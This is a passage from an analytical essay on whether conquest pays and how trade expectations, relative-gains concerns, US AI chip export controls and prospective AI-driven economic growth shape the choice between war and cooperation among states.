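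Angell was therefore largely right about the financial returns. That doesn't mean every winner was wrong to fight, because some never had the option of peace. Belgium could only submit to Germany or resist. For a country under attack, the gain from winning is the difference between victory and defeat, which may be very large even when both are worse than peace.

Angell argued that war was futile, though many people remember him as saying it had become impossible. He worried that governments would fight anyway because they believed it was profitable. But governments also fight for reasons other than profit. Federle and colleagues classified the causes of wars between states, often finding several for one war. They found nationalism in 57 wars, a shift in power or a security dilemma in 37, and long-term economic aims such as trade routes and resources in 35.

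Germany's federal constitution limited the taxes that the central government could raise, and in 1914 the country's leaders feared that Britain, France and Russia would outspend them on arms. Proof that a war would lose money would not have been enough to stop them, because they were comparing war with a future in which they expected to be weaker, rather than with the prosperity they had.

### Current trade and expected trade

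The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade encourages peace when leaders expect it to continue and encourages war when they expect to lose that trade. He and three critics debated the book in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016).

Copeland gives the example of a state that would produce 100 without foreign trade and 110 with it. Once the state has specialised in its exports, a sudden loss of trade would reduce its output to 85, because it would have to replace imports it no longer knows how to make. It therefore depends on trade for 25 of its output, more than the 10 that trade originally added.

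Suppose this state expects a war to leave it with 95 on average. If p is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth

110p + 85(1 − p).

Peace is worth more than war, which is valued at 95, only if p, the chance that trade continues, is above 0.4. Two governments with the same amount of trade today can therefore make different choices. One that thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing values peace at 107.5 and has no reason to fight, while one that thinks the chance is 20% values peace at 90 and prefers war.

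Copeland applied this reasoning to Germany in 1914. Germany traded heavily, but he argues that its leaders expected rivals with large empires to shut it out. His clearest case is Japan in 1941, after the United States had cut off its oil. Japanese leaders thought their economy might eventually recover, but the United States and the Soviet Union had their own oil and would keep growing in the meantime. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions lifted and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. According to Copeland, Roosevelt held firm because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union when the Soviets were needed to fight Hitler.

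Copeland covered 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, and found support for his theory in 86.7% of the relevant cases. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objected that every one of those periods ended in a crisis or a war, so Copeland would have missed any pairs of states that trade had kept at peace, as it may have done for Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. Fordham also thought that Copeland paid too little attention to domestic politics. In Japan, for example, assassinations had helped to produce a leadership that was willing to start a war many of its members thought they would probably lose.

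These objections weaken the claim that expected trade explains most great-power wars. They count less against the narrower point that today's trade is a poor guide to whether war is coming. Glick and Taylor found something similar using very different methods: pairs of countries that traded more were less likely to fight, but changes in a pair's trade did not help predict when they would fight.

If Copeland is right, a country that relies on imported AI chips might take more risks once it expects to lose them for good, even while deliveries continue. A supplier that wants to use this dependence without provoking a war would have to convince the country that it will keep getting chips if it behaves well.

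### Occupied France

German-occupied France is the strongest modern evidence that conquest can be profitable. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940, which left most of French industry standing. The armistice required France to pay for its own occupation. Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far more than the occupation cost, and spent the surplus on French goods.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
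|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

These figures, which Occhino and colleagues took from earlier historians, somewhat overstate the burden because official GDP missed a large black market. But they leave out what German forces seized, most of it in 1940. Adjusted for inflation, the payments totaled 111% of France's GDP in 1939, compared with 25% for the indemnity of 1871.

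Germany needed relatively few officials to collect this money. The French central bank credited francs to a German account, and the Germans used them to buy food, raw materials and manufactured goods. They also set the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half and made French goods cheap for German soldiers. France's government, based in Vichy, raised about 30% of the money from taxes, 36% by borrowing and 34% by creating money. It used price and wage controls and rationing to hold down inflation.

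Vichy's leaders collaborated because they thought it was less bad than letting the Germans seize goods by force. When they protested about the size of the charge, the German negotiator Hans Hemmen reminded them of the reparations the Allies had imposed on Germany after the First World War. He also admitted that with so much money the Germans could "buy the whole of France".

The historian Alan Milward estimated that the payments Germany received from all occupied countries equalled 40% of what it raised from its own taxes. He estimated that 42% of those payments came from France, so France alone provided the equivalent of about 17% of German tax revenue. Occhino and colleagues calculated that France's payments required the French to cut their consumption by 16% for twenty years.

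Vichy's payments to Germany were probably about the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact, according to research reported in The Wilson Quarterly (2008). Even that rate was hard to sustain because the French economy shrank under occupation, so Germany was taking a growing share of a smaller total.

Germany's profit from occupying France also depended on how it had won. The six-week campaign left a working tax system, a central bank and factories for Germany to exploit. Germany got less from people in the occupied Soviet Union, where the fighting had been much heavier and it treated them far more brutally. The money from France helped to pay for a larger war that left Germany ruined and divided.

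### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows how war can reduce the returns from conquest when the invader does not win quickly. A joint assessment by Ukraine's government, the World Bank, the European Commission and the United Nations put the cost of rebuilding at almost $588 billion over ten years. UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that this is nearly three times the country's estimated GDP for 2025.

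UN Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* gives two other totals from the same assessment, covering the war up to the end of 2025. Direct damage to buildings, power stations, roads and other property came to $195.1 billion, and economic and social losses, such as lost production, to $666.7 billion. The rebuilding estimate should not be added to these totals, because much of it would pay for repairing the same damage. *World Bank raises Ukraine's reconstruction needs estimate to $588 billion* reports that about 14% of Ukraine's housing was damaged or destroyed. Ukraine's output fell by nearly 29% in 2022, about three times the drop in an average war site.

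Russia's costs are harder to add up because its government keeps casualties and much of its war budget secret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia spent $149 billion on its armed forces in 2024, or 7.1% of its GDP. Western governments have frozen roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including up to 325,000 deaths.

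Official figures show that Russia's economy grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, despite the war in Ukraine. This fits the pattern that Federle and colleagues found for countries that fight mainly abroad. But output is a weak measure of who is winning or losing, because much of the growth came from making weapons that Russia then used up.

By the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, but the fighting had ruined much of what had been valuable there, including the huge Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol. Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, within two weeks of the invasion. Its reactors were largely undamaged, but Russia couldn't make use of them. Operators shut down the last working reactor in September 2022, and the plant supplied no electricity to the grid for the next three years. Many of its Ukrainian staff left, shelling repeatedly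 cut its power lines, and in 2023 the destruction of a dam drained the reservoir it had used for cooling.

Russia's gains, measured in money, come nowhere near these costs, but President Putin's stated aims were never mainly financial. He has described Russians and Ukrainians as one people and NATO's expansion as a threat.

### Can a conqueror still profit?

Political scientist Peter Liberman's 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?* makes the most systematic case that conquest can be profitable. He studied occupied Western Europe, Japan's empire, the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe and other cases, and found that a ruthless enough conqueror could take a lot from an industrial society. Modern economies produce far more than people need to survive, which leaves more to take. Railways, police records and telephones help an occupier keep control. Most people also have jobs and families to protect,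 so they keep working even when they hate the occupiers.

According to Liberman, France supplied about half of what Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway paid at higher rates. He attributed the decline of these economies to shortages of raw materials rather than to worker resistance.

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued that the returns to conquest have since fallen, at least in the most advanced countries. In the 1940s, factories made most of a product in one place, but multinational companies now spread production across many countries. A conqueror might capture a factory that makes one component and lose access to the others. Foreign companies would also be reluctant to invest under an occupier. Knowledge-based industries need people who exchange ideas freely and choose to solve hard problems, and an occupier would find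 it much harder to tell whether an engineer is thinking as hard as she can than to force a miner to dig coal and weigh what he produces.

The disagreement matters because an occupier's profit depends on how much production survives the invasion. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and an occupier can take 35% of what remains but must spend 10 a year to keep control. If output falls to 80, the occupier takes 28 and makes a profit of 18. If foreign suppliers leave and skilled people stop trying, so that output falls to 25, the same 35% share yields only 8.75, and the occupier loses 1.25.

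Liberman and Brooks may both be right about the economies they had in mind. Liberman's best evidence comes from a time when coal, steel and grain mattered most. Brooks accepted that conquest might still pay where an economy relies on natural resources or simpler production. Nobody has tested his argument on a leading technological economy, because no great power has conquered one since 1945. Governments may have avoided such conquests because they agree with him, but nuclear weapons and alliances explain their absence at least as well.

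### West Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan had tried to get rich by conquest, but did far better without it. Germany lost about a quarter of its prewar territory in 1945 and was then divided. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan, Manchuria and everything else it had conquered. By the end of the 1960s, Japan and West Germany had the world's second- and third-largest market economies, behind the United States.

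Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 partly because their country had almost no oil. Thirty years later Japan still had almost no oil. It imported nearly all the oil it used and paid for it by exporting goods such as ships, steel, cars and electronics. Rival producers lost some sales, but their countries gained cheaper goods and a rich new customer.

The winners made this possible. War usually depresses trade for years, but Glick and Taylor (2005), in an earlier version of *Collateral Damage*, mention the Allies' treatment of Germany and Japan as an exception, because the victors helped rebuild them. The United States also opened its market to both countries, protected them and kept the sea lanes safe. In Copeland's terms, Japanese leaders now had good reason to expect they could keep buying oil.

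This makes the two countries weaker evidence than they first appear. They show that a state can become rich without an empire if a stronger power keeps trade open and does not exploit its position, but not that a state would be safe relying on trade with a rival that might cut it off. Both countries also started with skilled workers and engineers, who had survived the bombing better than the buildings had.

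### Conquest in an automated economy

The case against conquest depends heavily on the occupier's need for workers. An occupier has to leave them enough to live on and persuade or force them to work, and the most talented may hold back or flee. Advanced AI could weaken all of these limits. If most wealth came from data centres, power plants and factories run by robots, an occupier might need the cooperation of very few people. No historical case tests this possibility, so what follows is inference from the cases above.

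Oil is the closest existing comparison, because a small workforce can produce great wealth from it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and seized its oilfields within days. It did not need a cooperative population of engineers and designers to make those fields valuable. But this kind of wealth can also take few people to destroy. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire when an American-led coalition drove them out in early 1991.

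These two effects work against each other. Suppose an economy is worth 100 to whoever controls it. If an occupier has a 90% chance of capturing it in working order and can then take 35% of its value, the expected gain is 31.5 before counting the cost of the war. If automation lets the occupier take 90%, because there are hardly any workers to pay, a 35% chance of capturing the economy intact gives the same expected gain. Automation therefore makes conquest more profitable only if the chance of capturing the economy intact stays above 35%.

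The defender could try to keep that chance low by placing explosives in important machines, keeping essential parts abroad or designing equipment to stop working without regular approval from its maker. The software that runs the robots would be even easier to protect, since its owners could copy it to another country and erase the original. Automation would not by itself undo the spread of production across countries that Brooks described, because a robot factory that needs foreign parts is nearly as useless without them as one staffed by people. The danger would grow if AI allowed one country to make everything it needed, because an invader could then capture the whole chain of production at once.

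Taiwan's chip plants already have some of these features. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train AI. Its plants depend on machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and software from the United States. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would leave the plants unable to operate because they need constant contact with foreign suppliers. The plants also still need thousands of skilled engineers. More automation would reduce that need, but an invader would still depend on the foreign suppliers.

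In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed using this fragility to deter China. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not capture them. This threat is hard to make believable because destroying the plants after a successful invasion would impoverish the Taiwanese too. Many people in occupied France kept their factories running for much the same reason. An automatic system could make the threat more convincing, but it might destroy the plants by mistake.

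Even a perfectly reliable threat to destroy the chip plants would deter only a government that wanted the chips. A government that mainly wanted to keep them from its rival might welcome the plants' destruction. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips, so destroying the plants would remove an economic reason to invade but not the national one.

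## When states care about their share more than the total

A government that would welcome the destruction of Taiwan's chip plants just to keep them from a rival judges outcomes partly by what the rival gets. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains, which are what a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to absolute gains, which are what it gains regardless of the rival. A government that cares enough about relative gains will refuse a peaceful deal that makes its own country richer if the rival would gain more.

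### A formula for relative gains

One number, r, can stand for how much a state minds each unit that its rival gains:

value of a deal to A = A's gain − r × B's gain.

State A cares only about absolute gains if r is 0, and only about the gap between the two states' gains if r is 1. If r is 1 for both states, their values always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose a deal would give A 3 and B 5. A values it at 3 − 5r, which is positive only if r is below 0.6. The table assumes that both states have the same r.

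| r | Value to A | Value to B | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | Accepts |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | Accepts |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | −1 | 2.6 | Refuses |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | Refuses |

B can often make the deal acceptable by giving A some of its gain. If both states have an r of 0.8 and B hands over 1, each gains 4 and values the deal at 4 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8. An even split works whenever both have an r below 1, but a higher r leaves fewer splits that both would accept. With an r of 0, each state would accept any share of the total of 8. With an r of 0.8, each insists on at least about 3.6, so A's share must be between about 3.6 and 4.4. Some gains are also hard to transfer. If B's engineers learn more than A's from a joint project, B cannot easily give A the extra experience.

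Concern for relative gains also makes agreements harder to keep. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two states that cared only about absolute gains could cooperate if each valued the next round at least half as much as the current one. If both have an r of 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 1.5 to each instead of 3, and mutual defection is worth 0.5 instead of 1. Exploiting a partner that cooperates is still worth 5, because the partner gets nothing. To cooperate, each state must now value the next round at least 78% as much as the current one. As r approaches 1, that figure approaches 100%.

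### Why a state might mind its rival's gains

In the 1980s many scholars argued that repeated dealings and international institutions could help states overcome anarchy, the lack of any authority above them that could protect them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco replied that these scholars had misunderstood the realists, who see states as competing for security. Realists think a partner may later become an enemy, so each state has to worry that if its partner gains more, the partner will turn that advantage into military strength or bargaining power.

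Grieco wrote the value of a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. This ranks deals in the same order as the formula above if r = k/(1 + k), so a k of 1.5 corresponds to an r of 0.6. However large k becomes, r stays below 1, so Grieco's realism does not amount to a zero-sum game. Even a state with a very large k would accept a deal in which both sides gained equally.

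Powell thought it was a mistake to treat this concern as a fixed preference. In a model he published in 1991, states care only about their own gains, but they may later be able to use force against each other. If the losses from fighting are small enough for force to be useful, a state has reason to refuse a deal that helps its rival more than itself, but the same two states can cooperate if those losses are too large for fighting to be worthwhile.

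An example shows how r can arise this way. Suppose A and B expect to bargain later over territory worth 100, with each getting a share equal to its chance of winning a war, and each unit of B's lead lowers A's chance by 2 percentage points. The deal that gives A 3 and B 5 creates a lead of 2, so A would lose 4 in the later bargain, more than the 3 it gains now. A refuses, although it does not care about B's wealth for its own sake. If each unit of lead lowered A's chance by only half a point, A would lose 1 later and would accept the deal.

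On Powell's account, reminding two rivals how rich they could become together will not help much if one of them expects to lose territory later because of the deal. A government might help more by making conquest harder.

In an exchange over these models (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons to care about relative gains. Evidence that states benefit from repeated cooperation would not settle the dispute. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that liberals cannot use a basic model of long-run cooperation to dismiss realists' worry about relative gains.

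### More than two states

Duncan Snidal found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more competitors. One way to see why is to suppose that A compares its own gain with its rivals' average gain. If r is 0.8 and B is A's only rival, A values the deal at 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 and refuses. If C is also a rival, equally important but outside the deal, B still gains more than A, but C gains nothing. The rivals' average gain falls to 2.5, and A values the deal at 3 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.

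Refusing can also leave A worse off than before. If A walks away and C takes its place, B gains 5, C gains 3, and A gains nothing, an outcome A values at −3.2. A state that worries about relative gains may therefore sign a deal mainly to stop another state from signing it.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid answering the realists' arguments. The example has the same weakness, because it treats B and C as equally dangerous. If A feared only B, C's presence would make little difference. This matters for AI because American officials worry far more about China than about any other competitor. Snidal's result would be more reassuring if several states of similar strength could build the most advanced systems.

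### How AI could raise or lower r

Wealth has usually taken a long time to become military power. A country that grew rich from textiles had to build steelworks, shipyards and an officer corps before its neighbours needed to fear it. AI could shorten that delay, particularly for work done on computers. A company that builds an AI system that excels at programming has also built much of what its government would need to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

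In the example above, A eventually loses 4 because of B's lead. If A values each year at 90% of the year before, and B needs ten years to turn its lead into military strength, that loss counts as about 1.4 today. A accepts the deal because it gains 3. If AI cuts the delay to one year, the loss counts as 3.6 and A refuses, even though the deal and A's attitude to B are the same. A longer delay also gives A time to catch up, so r will depend on whether a lead in AI lasts.

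Secure deterrence should keep r low. If each state can devastate the other after any attack, a modest economic lead hardly changes what either could win by force. AI would weaken this protection if it made a first strike on nuclear forces more likely to succeed. Few governments would threaten nuclear war over a cyberattack or a trade dispute, so a lead in AI could still be useful in those disputes even when nuclear deterrence is reliable. Some prizes, such as prestige, also depend on rank no matter how safe both countries are.

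A government's r can differ from deal to deal. If two rivals used AI to develop a cancer drug together, both would have healthier citizens and neither would gain much of a weapon. Deals over advanced chips are more difficult because a government can use the same chips to design drugs or to attack computer networks.

### What experiments show about people

Some evidence suggests that states take relative gains into account. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. Powell's account would predict this, though allies may also trade for other reasons, such as similar laws. Experiments on individuals make it easier to isolate the motive.

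Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about a possible trade policy. They randomly told each person that both countries would gain jobs, that the United States would gain jobs and its partner would lose them, or the reverse. On a four-point scale, average support was 2.78 and 2.74 in the two groups where the United States gained, a difference too small to be meaningful. Most people also showed little interest in helping foreigners, with only 22% favouring the policy when it would cost one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. The average respondent behaved like a state with an r close to 0.

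That average combined groups with opposite preferences. In a survey about two months earlier, half the sample had said that trade helped employment in partner countries and hurt it in the United States, while only 11% had said that it helped both. People who saw trade as zero-sum preferred the policy that eliminated jobs in the partner country to the one that benefited both countries. So did people who scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy over equality between groups, while those who scored low preferred the policy that benefited both. Political Science Now describes a follow-up in which Americans again supported the two policies about equally, while Canadians preferred the one that benefited both countries.

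Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, pointed out that the design mixes two reactions that could cancel out. A policy that destroys foreign jobs may appeal to respondents because it improves America's relative position, but some may dislike it because it hurts people. Yeung and Quek separated the two reactions in an experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the US-China trade war.

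Some respondents read about a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both the United States and another country. Half of this group also learned that the other country's citizens would gain much more than Americans. Others read about a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the other country. Half of these learned that the foreigners' losses would be greater than the Americans' gains. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 to 6.

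| Policy and partner | Basic description | With the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain, China | 4.40 | 3.69 when China gains more |
| Both gain, unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 when the partner gains more |
| US gains and partner loses, China | 3.39 | 2.82 when China's loss exceeds the US gain |
| US gains and partner loses, unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 when the partner's loss exceeds the US gain |

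People liked a shared gain less when the partner gained more. The drop was larger when the partner was China than when it was an unnamed country, where it was small enough that it could be chance. The average respondent still leaned towards the deal that helped China more, rating it above the midpoint of 3. But people also turned against a policy when they learned that it would hurt foreigners more, even if the foreigners were Chinese. A single r cannot describe the reactions to both gains and losses, since a state with a positive r would welcome the rival's larger loss.

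### Beliefs about a zero-sum world

Believing that the world is zero-sum is different from caring about relative gains. Someone who doesn't care about relative gains (r = 0) will still oppose a rival's gain if she thinks her own country must lose as a result. Better information could change her mind, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who simply wants her country to stay ahead.

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured the belief that one side's gain is another's loss among about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked how far people agreed with four statements. One was that when one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. The other three concerned ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens compared with non-citizens. People who agreed with one statement tended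 to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51.

People whose families had moved up in the world had lower scores. The researchers also used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries a similar question, to see whether growing up in a fast-growing economy has the same effect. Across 91,029 responses, each extra percentage point of annual growth during a person's first 20 years went with a score about 0.004 lower.

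That is a very small effect. If AI raised growth by ten percentage points a year for two decades, the same relationship would lower the score by about 0.04, and the data are of little use for predicting the effects of growth that fast. The growth might also have to reach ordinary households. When Chinoy and colleagues compared American generations, they used the incomes of the poorer half of the population, which had grown much faster before 1970 than since. Faster growth may slowly make people less suspicious of one another's success, but a government could not rely on that in a crisis over AI in the next few years.

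### US controls on AI chips

Survey respondents give up nothing by answering, but the US government has given up sales to slow China down. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes a series of controls since October 2022. The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for the most advanced AI, both military and civilian.

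If selling chips would give the United States 3 and China 5, blocking the sale makes sense only for a government with an r above 0.6. Nobody knows the real figures. American gains are smaller than Nvidia's revenue because the chips cost money to make, and China's gains depend on what its companies do with them. Still, the refusal shows that Washington was willing to give up some gains of its own to limit China's.

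The United States has not always been willing to give up chip sales to China. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. His administration eased the licensing rules in January 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% charge on the sales.

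In theory, such a charge can make a lopsided deal acceptable. If Chinese buyers pay an extra 1, the split changes from 3 and 5 to 4 and 4, and any American government with an r below 1 should agree. But if Nvidia pays the charge without raising its price, the money only moves from an American company to the American treasury. The United States still gains 3 and China still gains 5, though the charge may win over officials who want the revenue.

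Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. If the 25% charge applied to all of that, it brought in about $600 million. Three weeks later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped the shipments. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

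Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit for a single data centre, or a group of linked ones, is roughly the power of 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

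BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, presents the rule as closing a gap in existing restrictions to protect national security. Its announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

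A single American r is hard to infer from all this. A government that disliked China's gains in themselves would restrict chips, but so would the kind Powell described, which cared only about its own safety and feared what China would do with the chips. The reversals fit his account better, since a fixed dislike of Chinese gains would not explain why Washington loosened the controls and then tightened them. Officials may also have disagreed about how much the chips would help China or how much the sales were worth.

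### Are the controls worth their cost?

The security case for the controls is that computing power moves easily between civilian and military uses. An American company can sell a vaccine without strengthening the buyer's air force, but it cannot sell a chip that works only for medicine. If large AI systems soon become important in war, every chip China goes without now could matter later. Supporters of the controls also want to preserve the American lead in AI. They saw the rule on renting as overdue, because banning chip shipments to Shanghai achieves little if a company there can use the same chips in Malaysia.

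Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Sales to China could help pay for research on the next generation of American chips. Export controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those sales help them improve.

This objection becomes stronger over time, and a control that made sense when it began can become a mistake a few years later. Suppose the United States loses 3 a year from a control and China loses 5. Once Chinese chips make up half of the shortfall, China loses only 2.5, and the control is worthwhile to the United States only if r is above 1.2.

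However, Beijing's own policy weakens the objection, because it suggests that Nvidia would have lost many of these sales anyway. By July 2026 Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers for the H200, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible and that both governments were scrutinising them. A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chips had taken over much of the domestic market. If Chinese companies will buy Chinese chips whatever Washington does, the controls cost the United States less, but they also do less to slow China.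 The $2.4 billion of sales that autumn suggests that Chinese companies had not yet fully switched to Chinese chips.

The controls also do harm outside the two countries. Protests from industry and American allies helped end an earlier plan for worldwide licensing, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 and has now largely repealed. The five countries in the new rule may look for other suppliers, and China would be an obvious one.

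Finally, the controls affect whether China expects to keep getting American chips. By Copeland's reasoning, that expectation matters more than current deliveries. Chinese companies saw Washington ease its rules in January, waited until August for the first approved deliveries, and learned in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping. Beijing now has little reason to base its AI industry on American chips, even if Washington offers them again.

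## How a much larger economy would change the choice between sharing and fighting

The gains at stake in the dispute over chips are small next to what some researchers expect from advanced AI. If AI made the world economy hundreds of times larger, governments might have much less reason to fight over their shares of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made this argument in the most detail. He presented it in a talk in London (Drexler 2018) and in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

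Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong reason to take most of it. A side that took 90% would leave the other worse off than before. Drexler then supposes that AI multiplies the total a thousandfold. A side that keeps its original half ends up with 1,000 times what it had, and a side that takes 90% ends up with 1,800 times. Drexler thinks the second outcome looks only slightly better than the first from where the two sides stand today, so securing a good share matters far more than securing most of the total. He adds that trying to take most of it would be risky because it would provoke resistance.

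### When fighting puts the growth at risk

To test this with a simple example, suppose A and B hold 50 each. If they share, the total grows and each gets half. A could instead try to grab 90% of the total, leaving B with 10%. If the attempt fails, the conflict prevents the growth and A still has only its 50. How likely must success be before the grab is worth trying?

The answer depends on how A values wealth. With linear utility, each extra unit of wealth is worth the same no matter how much A already has. With logarithmic utility, each doubling is worth the same, so going from 50 to 100 is worth as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. Economists often prefer the logarithmic version because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone richer.

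Let g be the number of times the total grows. Sharing leaves A with 50g and a successful grab leaves it with 90g. With logarithmic utility, these are worth ln g and ln(1.8g) more than staying at 50, and a failed grab is worth nothing extra. The grab is worth trying if A's chance of success is above

ln g / ln(1.8g).

With linear utility, the chance must be above (50g − 50)/(90g − 50).

| Growth of the total | Chance of success needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of success needed, linear utility |
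|---|---|---|
| By half (g = 1.5) | 41% | 29% |
| Tenfold | 80% | 53% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 56% |

Growth makes A more cautious because A has more to lose. With logarithmic utility, taking 90% of the total instead of half adds about 0.59 to A's utility, however large the total is. Getting half of the larger total instead of staying at 50 adds 0.41 if the total grows by half and 6.91 if it grows a thousandfold. With linear utility, the effect soon levels off, and the chance of success A needs to justify trying for 90% never rises above 56%.

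A successful grab might also reduce growth. Suppose sharing would raise the total to 1,000, but a war would leave only 500 even if A won. A would get 450 by winning (90% of 500) and 500 by sharing (half of 1,000). With these shares, the grab is a mistake once fighting reduces the final total by more than about 44%, even if A is certain to win and whatever its utility function.

Growth adds less to the case for sharing when defeat would already be a disaster. If a failed grab left A with 5 instead of 50, a government with logarithmic utility would need an 80% chance of success to justify the attempt even without growth. Thousandfold growth would raise that only to 94%. For two states that can already devastate each other, the prospect of abundance therefore adds less to the case for peace than Drexler's example suggests.

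### When fighting only changes the shares

Now suppose that the total grows no matter who wins, and that A gets 90% of it if a grab succeeds and 10% if it fails. With logarithmic utility, A needs a 73% chance of success to justify a grab, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. In the first case A gets 15 if the grab fails, 75 if it shares and 135 if the grab succeeds. In the second it gets 10,000, 50,000 or 90,000. The chance needed is the same because logarithmic utility depends only on the ratios between the outcomes, which don't change. With linear utility the chance needed is 50% at any size.

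Growth therefore favours sharing when fighting would endanger that growth, but makes no difference when fighting would only redistribute the gains. A war that destroyed power stations and chip plants would be closer to endangering growth. Stealing a rival's AI models or forcing it to give up a supplier could be closer to redistributing the gains, since the data centres would keep running. A failed attempt to take a larger share might also only delay growth by a few years, which a patient government would not consider a great loss.

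The growth may be easier to share than land or oil. Drexler points out that more of what people value could take the form of information, which one country can use without leaving less for another. If A discovers a cure, B can use the formula too. But A can still keep the formula secret or charge for it, so the two governments could quarrel over access.

### How much governments would value the extra wealth

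Drexler himself doubts that logarithmic utility describes people well when the sums are so large. He compares someone who has $100,000 a year and might get $200,000 with someone who will receive either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the two differences matter equally, but Drexler thinks most people would care much more about the first.

If he is right, the table understates how much growth discourages greed. Suppose each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before. If failure forfeits the growth, A needs a 53% chance of success when the total grows by half, and more than 99.9% when it grows a thousandfold. But someone who cares little about the difference between $100 million and $200 million would also be less afraid of ending up with the smaller sum. If the growth is safe whoever wins, a government that loses still gets 10% of a thousandfold total, or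 200 times what it started with. It would then have little to gain or lose by fighting, so pride or ideology might decide whether it does.

Drexler notes that the argument also depends on governments looking far enough ahead to face, in effect, a single decision about a very large expansion. Ten doublings would make the economy about a thousand times larger. A government that considered all ten together would need a 92% chance of success, but one that decided before each doubling, looking no further than that one, would need only 54% each time.

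A government must also believe the growth is coming. Suppose a government with logarithmic utility sees a 10% chance of thousandfold growth and otherwise expects the total to grow by half. A grab is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 64%, compared with 92% if the government were certain of thousandfold growth. In 2018 Drexler said that policymakers would not seriously discuss such growth. He wanted experts from rival countries to work out draft agreements unofficially, so that governments would have something to adopt once events changed their minds.

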